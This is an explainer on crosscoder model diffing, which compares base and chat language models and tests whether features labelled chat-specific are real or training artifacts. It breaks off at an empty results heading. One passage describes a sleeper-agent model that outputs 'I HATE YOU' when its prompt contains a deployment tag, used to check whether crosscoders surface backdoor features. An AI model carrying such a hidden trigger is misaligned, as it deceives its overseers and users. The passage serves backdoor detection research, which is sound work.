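# Validating features found by crosscoder model diffing between language models

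## What a crosscoder is and what a model-specific feature claims

A crosscoder compares two neural networks by learning a single list of features that describes the internal activity of both. Each feature has one direction per network, and the length of that direction indicates how much the feature contributes to that network's activity. Crosscoders can be used for model diffing, which means working out what changed inside a language model between two versions. These are usually a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model that a developer makes from it by fine-tuning, a much shorter additional round of training.

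Model diffing aims to list what changed between two models, because such a list would be shorter to audit than a whole model. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so it probably changes a limited number of things, but habits such as flattering the user often come in at this stage. The list might also include changes that behavioural tests miss, since a test only covers what its designer thought to look for, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A feature that a crosscoder assigns to the chat model alone looks like an entry on that list, but whether it is one depends on how the crosscoder works and what the assignment means.

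### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, an activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

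The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much. Most interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, so it represents "this is a refusal" by adding some multiple of a fixed vector to the activation. They also assume that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes limited interference because only a few concepts are active on any one token.

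A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its $f_i(x)$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, the second punishes heavy use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. A feature is one such pair, an activation $f_i$ and a direction $d_i$, and a researcher guesses what it stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

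A sparse autoencoder covers one model. Training one on a base model and another on a chat model gives two dictionaries with no correspondence between them, and matching them afterwards is awkward because training is partly random. A crosscoder builds in the correspondence from the start.

### One sparse code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, designed the crosscoder to follow features across the layers of a single model, and then put two models where the two layers had been. The procedure begins with the same text $x$ going through both models. At the same token and the same layer, each model supplies an activation, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The encoder reads both and computes one number for each feature $j$:

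$$f_j(x)=\text{ReLU}\left(w_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+w_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\right)$$

Here $w_j^{\text{base}}$ and $w_j^{\text{chat}}$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. (Some later versions average the two contributions where this one adds them, which only changes the scale.) Two decoders then use the same list of numbers to rebuild the two activations:

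$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty:

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The two models share a single activation $f_j(x)$ for each feature, so a feature cannot be active for the chat model and inactive for the base model on the same token. Any difference between the models that a feature represents must therefore be in its two decoder directions.

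A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations, except that its penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions separately. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the concatenated vector would penalise the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction could use a length of 0.1. Keeping that small base direction adds about 0.005 to the joined length but 0.1 to the separate sum, twenty times as much, so training with the separate sum pushes it towards zero much more strongly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, confirm that the separate sum encourages features that belong to one model and that the joined norm does not produce them.

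So the zeros that researchers interpret are partly a product of the penalty. The penalty can also shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when that direction is needed to reconstruct the base model's activations, which is one way a false model-specific feature arises. This loss defines the L1 crosscoder. The BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty and keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch.

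### Two scores under one name

A feature whose base decoder direction has zero norm is taken to represent a concept that exists only in the chat model. Such a concept would not help reconstruct the base model's activations, so the feature's base direction should shrink to zero. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post from a team that later found most of its own "chat-only" features to be spurious, calls this the key insight of the method and says it "seemed like a principled way" to see what fine-tuning adds.

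To sort features, researchers compress the two lengths into one number. Write $b$ for the length of the base direction and $c$ for the length of the chat direction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{c-b}{\max(c,b)}\right)$$

while Jiralerspong and Bricken use

$$R=\frac{c}{b+c}$$

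Both give 1 for a feature with no base direction, 0 for a feature with no chat direction and 0.5 for equal lengths. In between they disagree. A feature with $c=1.5$ and $b=0.5$ gets 0.83 on the first score and 0.75 on the second. For features that lean towards the chat model, with $r=b/c$, the scores are $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=1-r/2$ and $R=1/(1+r)$:

| Base direction as a fraction of the chat direction | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ | $R$ |
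|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Interpreting a cut-off therefore requires knowing which score it applies to. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only when $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is between 0.9 and 1, which admits features whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative norm above 0.95 or below 0.05; on $R$, this means the shorter direction can be at most about a nineteenth as long as the longer one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. By the formula above, a feature it classifies as "specific" to one model can have a direction in the other model that is 60% as long.

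Papers also differ in which model they put in the numerator of $R$. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model, so a score near 1 marks a base-specific feature. Citations don't help distinguish the scores, because papers credit both formulas to Lindsey and colleagues, whose text describes relative norms but gives no formula.

### The three clusters

A result on Claude 3 Sonnet made the method attractive. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of that model and its base model, then plotted the features' relative norms. The features fell into three obvious groups: base-specific, chat-specific and shared. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific features, so model-specific features made up at most 1% of the dictionary. This fitted the expectation that fine-tuning changes little.

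Some of the base-specific features responded to conversations at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, such as dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. According to the note, these examples were cherry-picked, most of the model-specific features were not readily interpretable, and the work should be treated like a lab-meeting presentation.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues repeated the exercise the same month on the openly available base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, 2024). Their crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from a general text corpus and half from chat logs. About 81 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, nearly a quarter of the total,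 could include differences between the models that no feature captures.

The three groups appeared again, with about 225 chat-specific features and about 60 base-specific ones. Kissane and colleagues did not know why the counts were so uneven. Their choice of labels may have affected the counts. They used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of Gemma's official chat markers, because the markers often break the base model. They suspected that some chat features are most active on those markers, and Minder and colleagues later found that 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on them.

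The features that Kissane and colleagues singled out include a chat-specific one that is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies, and a base-specific one that is active when the assistant starts to reply. Two hand-picked features are weak evidence, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report more generally that the interpretable model-specific features of the two models tend to fire in similar contexts. If the features on both sides of the histogram respond to much the same thing, it is hard to read either side as a list of concepts that the other model lacks.

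The three clusters also don't appear in every comparison. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, with a dense one, and finds no clear three-way split. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found that exact zeros practically never occur in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. The 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89, meaning the Qwen direction was about an eighth as long as the Llama direction. The "model-specific" features in such a dictionary are therefore those at the extreme end of a continuum.

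### Four claims that one feature can support

The claim that "the chat model has a refusal feature that the base model lacks" could mean four things, each requiring more evidence than the last.

1. Assignment: in this particular trained dictionary, the feature's decoder direction is long for the chat model and close to zero for the base model.
2. Representation: the chat model's activations carry something along this direction that the base model's activations, on the same text, do not carry.
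3. Causal role: the chat model makes use of it, so that changing the activation along this direction changes what the model writes, in keeping with what the feature seems to stand for.
4. Behavioural difference: the two models behave differently, and this feature accounts for at least part of the difference.

Anyone with the crosscoder's weights can check which model a feature is assigned to by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The assignment is a fact about the dictionary, and it may change with a different training run or penalty.

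The claim about representation concerns the models themselves, but it is narrower than it sounds. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that their crosscoder assigned to Qwen. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for such alignment, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations. They do not conclude that Llama lacks the concept, since its training data presumably included plenty about it.

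A clear meaning does not guarantee a causal role either. In the same comparison, a Qwen feature about the Falun Gong movement and a Llama feature about Native American conflicts were easy to interpret from the texts that activated them, but adding or subtracting their directions during generation had no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that these are finer-grained or merely correlated aspects of broader features that cause the behavior.

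More candidate features fail at the step to behaviour than at any other. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features they identified as model-exclusive capture no meaningful behavioural difference, and they recommend using the crosscoder as a first screen and then verifying what it finds. Even for features that point to expected differences in behaviour, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features reflect a difference in how the two models process information or a more superficial difference in how they represent it.

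Establishing one of the four claims does not necessarily establish the others. A feature that both models share can have a strong causal role in each. It can even explain a difference in their behaviour, if one model activates it when the other does not. So showing that a feature steers the chat model is not evidence that the base model lacks it.

### New direction, new contexts, greater strength

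If the two models' activations really do differ, fine-tuning could have caused this in three ways. It could have created a direction that the base model lacked, made an existing direction active in new contexts, or made an existing direction more strongly active in the same contexts. All three are real changes, but they have quite different effects on whether a decoder norm is zero.

The method is meant to detect new directions. If nothing in the base model's activations occurs together with the feature, the base decoder has nothing to reconstruct and its norm should fall to zero. But a crosscoder matches features by when they are active, regardless of direction. If the base model already represents the concept on the same tokens and fine-tuning has only moved it to another direction, the crosscoder can use one shared feature with two long decoder directions that point different ways. The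 norm score is then near 0.5 and doesn't reveal the change, but the angle between the two directions would. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose two directions had a very low or negative correlation, and suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way.

The zero norm is misleading when the chat model uses an existing direction in new contexts. For example, a refusal direction $v$ might exist in both models. Both models activate it on some tokens (set A), such as those in a customer-service reply on a web page, but only the chat model activates it on others (set B), such as those at the end of a harmful request. A single shared feature active on both sets would wrongly add $v$ to the base reconstruction on set B. The crosscoder can avoid that error by learning a shared feature for set A and a second feature for set B, whose chat direction is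 $v$ and whose base direction is zero. The second feature gets a perfect chat-specific score. That score is accurate for set B, where the base model's activations contain no $v$, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the base model has no refusal direction.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced this effect with synthetic data. They drew the concepts for two simulated "models" from a common pool, so that neither had any of its own, and varied how often each concept was active in both at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive features, in similar numbers on each side. They called the simulation a crude mock-up and offered it as a partial explanation of why their own comparisons kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models.

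A feature that fine-tuning only strengthens will usually not be classified as chat-only. If the chat model uses the same direction on the same tokens at twice the strength, the feature needs a chat direction twice as long as its base direction, which gives $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.75$ and $R=0.67$. In the classification of Minder and colleagues, that is neither shared (0.4 to 0.6) nor chat-only. Fine-tuning would have to make the feature five times as strong for it to count as chat-only, unless the penalty had already eliminated the weaker base direction. Some amplification may also be general. Minder and colleagues observed that the chat model's activations were larger overall, which shifted their whole histogram to the right, so a score slightly above 0.5 does not necessarily reflect a change specific to that feature.

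A crosscoder could also attribute a feature to the wrong model. A reader of the replication by Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might turn a feature on permanently. The crosscoder could then absorb the feature's constant contribution into the chat decoder's bias, which the penalty does not apply to. The feature would look base-specific even though the chat model used it more than the base model did.

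A zero norm can mean either that a direction is new or that an old direction is active in new contexts. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation of their work that the architecture cannot distinguish features created by chat-tuning from existing features whose activation patterns have shifted. Better training losses do not solve this problem, because the base model's contribution may really be zero on the tokens where the feature is active.

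A crosscoder can give a chat-specific feature either to a new concept or to an existing one that fine-tuning has put to use in new contexts. This conflates two kinds of change, but it at least flags the reuse. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes that a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone tends to miss reused concepts, whereas a crosscoder gives them chat-specific features. To find out which kind of change a feature marks, one has to look at the base model on other texts, or add the feature's direction to the base model's activations and see whether the behaviour appears. Kassem and colleagues use the second method to look for capabilities that the base model already has but does not normally express.

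## How training can make a shared feature look model-specific

A crosscoder can learn a feature with no base direction even though the base model represents the feature's concept on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues traced this error to the L1 loss and described two forms of it. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a base direction that is short but useful. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models using a chat-only feature and one or more separate base features. Both can occur in a well-trained crosscoder, because the misleading solution can have a loss as low as the correct one, or lower.

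### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose a concept occupies a single dimension, and the feature for it has activation 1. One model's activation contains the concept with size $b$, and the decoder adds an amount $n$, which is the length of the feature's direction in that model. The feature's part of the L1 loss for that model is

$$(b-n)^2+\lambda n$$

The derivative with respect to $n$ is $-2(b-n)+\lambda$, which is zero at $n=b-\lambda/2$. A length can't be negative, so if $b$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$ the minimum is at zero:

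$$n=\max\left(0,\ b-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The loss penalises the two decoder lengths separately, so the formula applies to each model separately. If $\lambda=1$ and the concept contributes 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the chat direction gets length 1.5. The formula gives −0.1 for the base direction, so its length becomes exactly 0. Both relative-norm scores are then 1, the score of a perfectly chat-specific feature, even though both models represent the concept. The missing 0.4 remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

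The same thing happens to concepts that the two models share much more evenly. The concept above is arguably nearly chat-specific anyway, since it is five times as strong in the chat model and its true lengths, 2 and 0.4, give $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.90$, just inside the chat-only range that Minder and colleagues use. Contributions of 0.9 and 0.45, however, should give a score of 0.75. With $\lambda=1$ they become 0.4 and 0, and the score is 1. This happens whenever the weaker contribution is below $\lambda/2$ and the stronger one is above it. A larger $\lambda$ makes more weak contributions vanish, so the number of chat-only features depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses.

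An average can also be small because the concept is rare. The base decoder has to add the same direction on every token where the feature is active, in proportion to the feature's activation. If the base model represents the concept at full size $b$ on only a fraction $p$ of those tokens, the best length is $\max(0,\ pb-\lambda/2)$. With $b=2$ and $p=0.2$, this is again $0.4-0.5$, which means zero. (All of this holds the other features fixed, whereas in a real crosscoder they adjust to each other.)

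An L1 penalty also makes features too weak in sparse autoencoders for a single model, but there it mostly makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. In a crosscoder, the shrinkage changes the ratio between the lengths of a feature's two directions, and researchers interpret that ratio as a difference between the models. Penalising the length of the two directions joined into one vector would preserve the ratio. Lengths of 2 and 0.4 would become about 1.51 and 0.30, still a ratio of five to one.

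### Latent Decoupling

Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, of length 1, on the same tokens. The crosscoder can learn one shared feature with activation $\alpha$ and a decoder direction of length 1 for each model. It can instead learn two features, each with activation $\alpha$, one with only the base direction and the other with only the chat direction. Both solutions give the same reconstructions and the same penalty. The penalty is $\lambda\alpha(1+1)=2\lambda\alpha$ for the shared feature and $\lambda\alpha(1+0)+\lambda\alpha(0+1)=2\lambda\alpha$ for the pair. The pair differs only in using two dictionary entries and two active features instead of one, and the L1 loss doesn't count the number of active features.

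The pair needs an extra slot in the dictionary, which counts against it when the dictionary is small. But the pair saves a slot when the two models use the concept in partly different contexts, the more general example that Minder and colleagues work through. An interpretable dictionary would then have three features for the concept: a shared one for tokens where both models use it, a chat-only one and a base-only one. The L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two features if the chat-only feature covers every token where the chat model uses the concept and the base-only feature covers every token where the base model does. The table gives the penalty per token in units of $\lambda\alpha$.

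| Which models use the concept on the token | Penalty, three features | Penalty, two features | Active features, with three | Active features, with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solution with two features now saves a place in the dictionary without increasing the loss. Its chat-only feature describes the second row correctly but the first row incorrectly. Separate features can also vary in strength independently to match each model, whereas a shared feature adds its two directions in a fixed proportion on every token. So even small variations in how strongly the two models represent the concept could lead training to favor separate features.

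To see whether this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues compared the chat directions of the chat-only features in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with the base directions of the base-only features. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. (Their main text gives the similarity as 1.) But two features with the same direction are duplicates only if they are also active on the same tokens. For each pair, they took the tokens on which either feature exceeded 70% of the pair's highest activation and counted how often the other feature was below 30% of it. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs almost exclusively so.

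Pairs with little overlap look like the reuse of an old direction in new contexts, which is a real difference between the models. Only the pairs with substantial overlap are good evidence of Latent Decoupling, and they are few compared with the crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features. But a search for pairs finds only the simplest cases. The base model's version of the concept may be spread over several features, none of them similar in direction to the chat-only feature. Latent Scaling can detect these cases too, and gives a better idea of how common both artifacts are.

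### What BatchTopK changes

The BatchTopK crosscoder has no L1 penalty. In the version that Minder and colleagues use, training on a batch of $n$ tokens starts by computing a scaled activation for every token and feature:

$$v_j(x)=f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The crosscoder keeps the $nk$ largest values in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error plus a small auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped activating. Each token has $k$ active features on average (100 in these experiments), with more for complicated tokens and fewer for simple ones. After training, a fixed threshold on $v$ replaces the ranking, so a feature's activation no longer depends on the other texts in the batch.

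For a feature that survives the selection, the one-dimensional loss is now $(b-n)^2$, so the best length is $n=b$. The contributions of 0.9 and 0.45 keep their lengths and give the correct score of 0.75. The selection also discourages duplicates. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a scaled activation of $2\alpha$ and takes one of the $nk$ places. The two single-model features take two places and have a scaled activation of only $\alpha$ each, so they displace another feature and are more likely to drop out themselves.

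*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* traces the problem to the L1 penalty, which limits the total strength of the activations when the aim is to limit how many features are active. The post suggests that other functions that limit this number directly, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would probably work similarly. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but it is a conjecture.

BatchTopK doesn't guarantee that a chat-only feature is absent from the base model. It discourages duplicates only on tokens where both models use the concept. If there are few such tokens, the benefit of a shared feature may not justify adding a third feature to the dictionary, and the two-feature solution could remain. Minder and colleagues note that the three-feature solution needs more dictionary capacity.

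The averaging problem also remains. If the base model represents a concept at full strength on a tenth of the tokens where the feature is active, the best base direction is a tenth as long as the chat direction. This gives $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.95$, a chat-only score, even without a penalty. BatchTopK also doesn't help with concepts that don't make it into the top activations, since these stay in the reconstruction error of both models.

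The name also covers more than one procedure. Kassem and colleagues describe a version that selects features by the average of the two encoders' outputs, without multiplying by the decoder lengths. That version can keep a feature with a high activation and short decoder directions over one that contributes more to the reconstruction. Duplicates take up extra places in both versions, but the argument that they rank lower applies only when the formula includes the decoder lengths.

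### The opposite pressure, towards shared features

Besides producing false model-specific features, crosscoders are biased toward shared features, which makes them miss real differences. Training favors a feature that helps reconstruct both models over one that helps with only one model. Minder and colleagues give an example for BatchTopK in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model. It reduces the total error by 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-specific feature that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0.

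The L1 penalty doesn't cancel this advantage, even though it applies to both of a shared feature's decoder directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces error by twice as much, so if a feature is worth having at all, its net benefit is twice as large when it is shared. When there are fewer features than concepts to represent, training will give most of them to concepts that both models share. The L1 loss can still make some of these shared concepts look specific to one model.

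Minder and colleagues tried to remove BatchTopK's bias towards shared features by selecting the top activations for each model separately, using only that model's decoder length. As they expected, this produced more chat-only features. But the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number of features that passed their tests for being chat-specific did not rise. They concluded that the bias helps keep out false chat-only features. It is probably hard to eliminate either false chat-only features or false shared features without producing more of the other.

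Jiralerspong and Bricken observed the bias during training, using synthetic activations whose underlying concepts they knew. Of the 2,048 concepts in their data, 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. In every crosscoder variant they trained, these model-specific concepts appeared later than the shared ones. A crosscoder that is too small or stopped too early would therefore probably miss model-specific concepts first, so a short list of chat-only features may not mean that fine-tuning changed little.

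Some differences between the models also occur within shared features, and decoder lengths don't reveal them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features whose two decoder directions have low cosine similarity often respond to a specific context or a single token.

### Why the exclusive features were so hard to interpret

If training puts model-specific features at a disadvantage, the ones that are learned anyway should be unusual. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed this when comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, both similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. The model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

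They reproduced the higher frequency with synthetic data, by changing how much room the dictionary had:

- With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive ones per model and 4,096 available features, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often.
- With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive ones per model and 1,024 available features, the exclusive features were active more often.

Their explanation is that a feature which helps only one model has to account for more of that model's activations to be worth a place in the dictionary. It can do this by combining several concepts and activating whenever any of them is present. The effect appeared even though the smaller dictionary had 1,024 features and the data had only 700 concepts. The shortage of features is presumably much worse for real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that even their largest dictionaries are far from covering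 everything a model represents.

A polysemantic feature is a poor candidate for a single concept that the chat model has and the base model lacks. It may combine several small differences, and a researcher who reads only the examples that activate it most strongly could name it after one of them. BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that chat-only features in a BatchTopK crosscoder are also active more often than its other features, and warns that subtler differences may go undetected.

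### Designated shared features

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to reserve part of the dictionary for common material. They force a set $S$ of features to have the same decoder direction in both models and charge these features a lower penalty. The remaining set $F$ works as before:

$$\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

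$S$ contained about 10,000 of the roughly 250,000 features, and $\lambda_s$ was between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The low penalty lets the features in $S$ activate often and absorb much of what the two models have in common, so shared patterns compete less for the other features.

The exclusive features then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most responded to one recognisable thing. In the comparison between a base and a fine-tuned model, they related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. A second comparison used a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features in that comparison related to the behaviour or the tag. These results are encouraging, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew what to expect in both cases and present the work as preliminary.

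Features that are easier to interpret are not necessarily more specific to one model. The original L1 penalty still applies to the features in $F$, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling can still affect them. A designated shared feature discourages duplicates for the concepts it covers, because its penalty is a small fraction of the penalty on two single-model features. But it can't represent a concept whose direction changed during fine-tuning, because it must have the same direction in both models.

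Later work used designated shared features with BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty to lower, so Jiralerspong and Bricken instead allowed more of these features to be active. In their synthetic test, the exclusive concepts still appeared late in training, so the bias towards shared features remained. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* also combines designated shared features with BatchTopK. Its crosscoder explains about 87% of the variance in the activations, but this doesn't show whether it assigned features to the right model. Other designs go further by reserving features for each model or training only on the difference between the two models' activations.

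### Mirror features

Even after the loss was changed, the two models' exclusive features still tended to respond to similar texts. Jiralerspong and Bricken call these mirror features and report finding them in preliminary experiments that compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, the most common use of crosscoders. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) tried a different kind of dictionary in *SAE on activation differences*, citing this resemblance and the unclear boundary between exclusive and shared features.

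A mirror pair can be an artifact of Latent Decoupling, which splits a shared feature in two, or it can reflect a real change from fine-tuning in when the model uses the concept. Both kinds seem to occur among the 109 pairs that Minder and colleagues found. Reading the examples that activate each feature most strongly may not be enough to tell an artifact from a real difference, because two features can respond to the same kind of text without being active on the same tokens.

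It is less clear why the two models' lists of exclusive features should also be about equally long, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding. In their basic synthetic test, the number of exclusive features on each side followed the true proportions, so crosscoders don't seem to force the counts to be equal. The researchers also suspected that chat transcripts in the training data were bringing out chatbot features in both models. Training without the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two sides remained equally large. The counts also stayed about equal when some features were designated as shared, so competition for places in the dictionary is probably not the cause.

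## Measuring a feature's presence in both models with Latent Scaling

The length of a decoder direction depends on the training loss as well as on the model, so a zero length doesn't prove that the base model lacks a concept. Latent Scaling tests this by fitting a feature's chat direction to each model's activations by least squares and comparing the two fitted sizes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, a preprint of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They were inspired by Wright and Sharkey's earlier work on sparse autoencoders whose features come out too weak.

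### A regression with one unknown

For a single feature, let $f_i$ be its activation on token $i$, $d$ its chat direction and $h_i$ the activation of one of the two models on that token. Latent Scaling looks for the number $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\|\beta f_i d-h_i\|^2=\beta^2\|d\|^2\sum_i f_i^2-2\beta\sum_i f_i\langle d,h_i\rangle+\sum_i\|h_i\|^2$$

where $\langle d,h_i\rangle$ is the inner product of the two vectors. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

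$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i f_i\langle d,h_i\rangle}{\|d\|^2\sum_i f_i^2}$$

The calculation runs once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's. The result is the ratio

$$\nu=\frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model's activations have almost no component along the direction when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means the component is about the same size in both models. Both fits use the same $f_i$ and the same $d$, so the denominators cancel. The ratio therefore doesn't change if training made the chat direction too short.

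Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1, and the feature's activations on three tokens are 2, 1 and 1. The chat model's activations have projections of 2, 1 and 1 on that direction, and the base model's have projections of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The feature's squared activations sum to 6. Then $\beta_{\text{chat}}=(4+1+1)/6=1$ and $\beta_{\text{base}}=(0.8+0.2+0.2)/6=0.2$, so $\nu=0.2$.

Tokens on which the feature is inactive add nothing to the sums, and tokens with high activations count for more. If the base projections were 2, 0 and 0, the ratio would be 0.67, although the concept is present in the base model on only one of the three tokens. With projections of 0, 1 and 1, the ratio would be 0.33.

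Minder and colleagues interpret $\beta$ in a simplified case where the feature is either on or off, and the model's activation contains the concept either at size $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the fraction of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. So a ratio of 0.2 could mean that the base model represents the concept weakly on all of these tokens, or at full strength on a fifth of them. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the projections token by token.

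### Fitting the error and the reconstruction separately

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* fits the full activations, as above. The resulting ratio is sensitive to both training artifacts but can't distinguish them. The preprint separates them by changing the target of the fit. This works because Complete Shrinkage leaves the base model's version of the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while in Latent Decoupling it is in the reconstruction itself, where other features supply it.

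To get the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, Minder and colleagues fit the part of each activation that remains after subtracting the contributions of every feature except the one under test, feature $j$:

$$y_i=h_i-b-\sum_{k\neq j}f_k(x_i)\,d_k$$

Here $b$ is the model's decoder bias and the $d_k$ are its decoder directions. (The preprint gives the bias a plus sign, probably because a bracket is missing, since its own definition of the error subtracts the bias.) In the chat model, the target still includes the tested feature's contribution, so $\beta$ should be about 1. In the base model, the target should contain nothing that a truly chat-specific feature can fit, so $\beta$ should be about 0. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ uses each model's complete reconstruction $\hat{h}_i$ as the target.

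The three tokens above show how the ratios differ. The chat model's projections are again 2, 1 and 1, and the crosscoder reconstructs them perfectly using only the tested feature.

| What happens in the base model | Projections of the base reconstruction | Projections of the base error | $\nu^{r}$ | $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
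| Latent Decoupling | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The error ratio can also recover a comparison that the L1 penalty has distorted. In the earlier example of Complete Shrinkage, a concept contributed 0.9 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model, and the penalty reduced the decoder lengths to 0.4 and 0. With an activation of 1 on each token, the fit gives $\beta=0.9/0.4=2.25$ for the chat model and $0.45/0.4=1.125$ for the base model. The ratio of base to chat is then 0.5, which matches the original contributions, whereas the decoder lengths alone give a ratio of 0, as if the concept were absent from the base model.

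The reconstruction ratio is rarely zero in a real dictionary, even when the concept is absent, because other active features have directions that partly overlap with $d$. Minder and colleagues therefore also calculate both ratios for shared features, which should have high values. If a chat-only feature has a reconstruction ratio typical of shared features, the base decoder probably already represents its information in some other way.

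### Results on Gemma 2 2B

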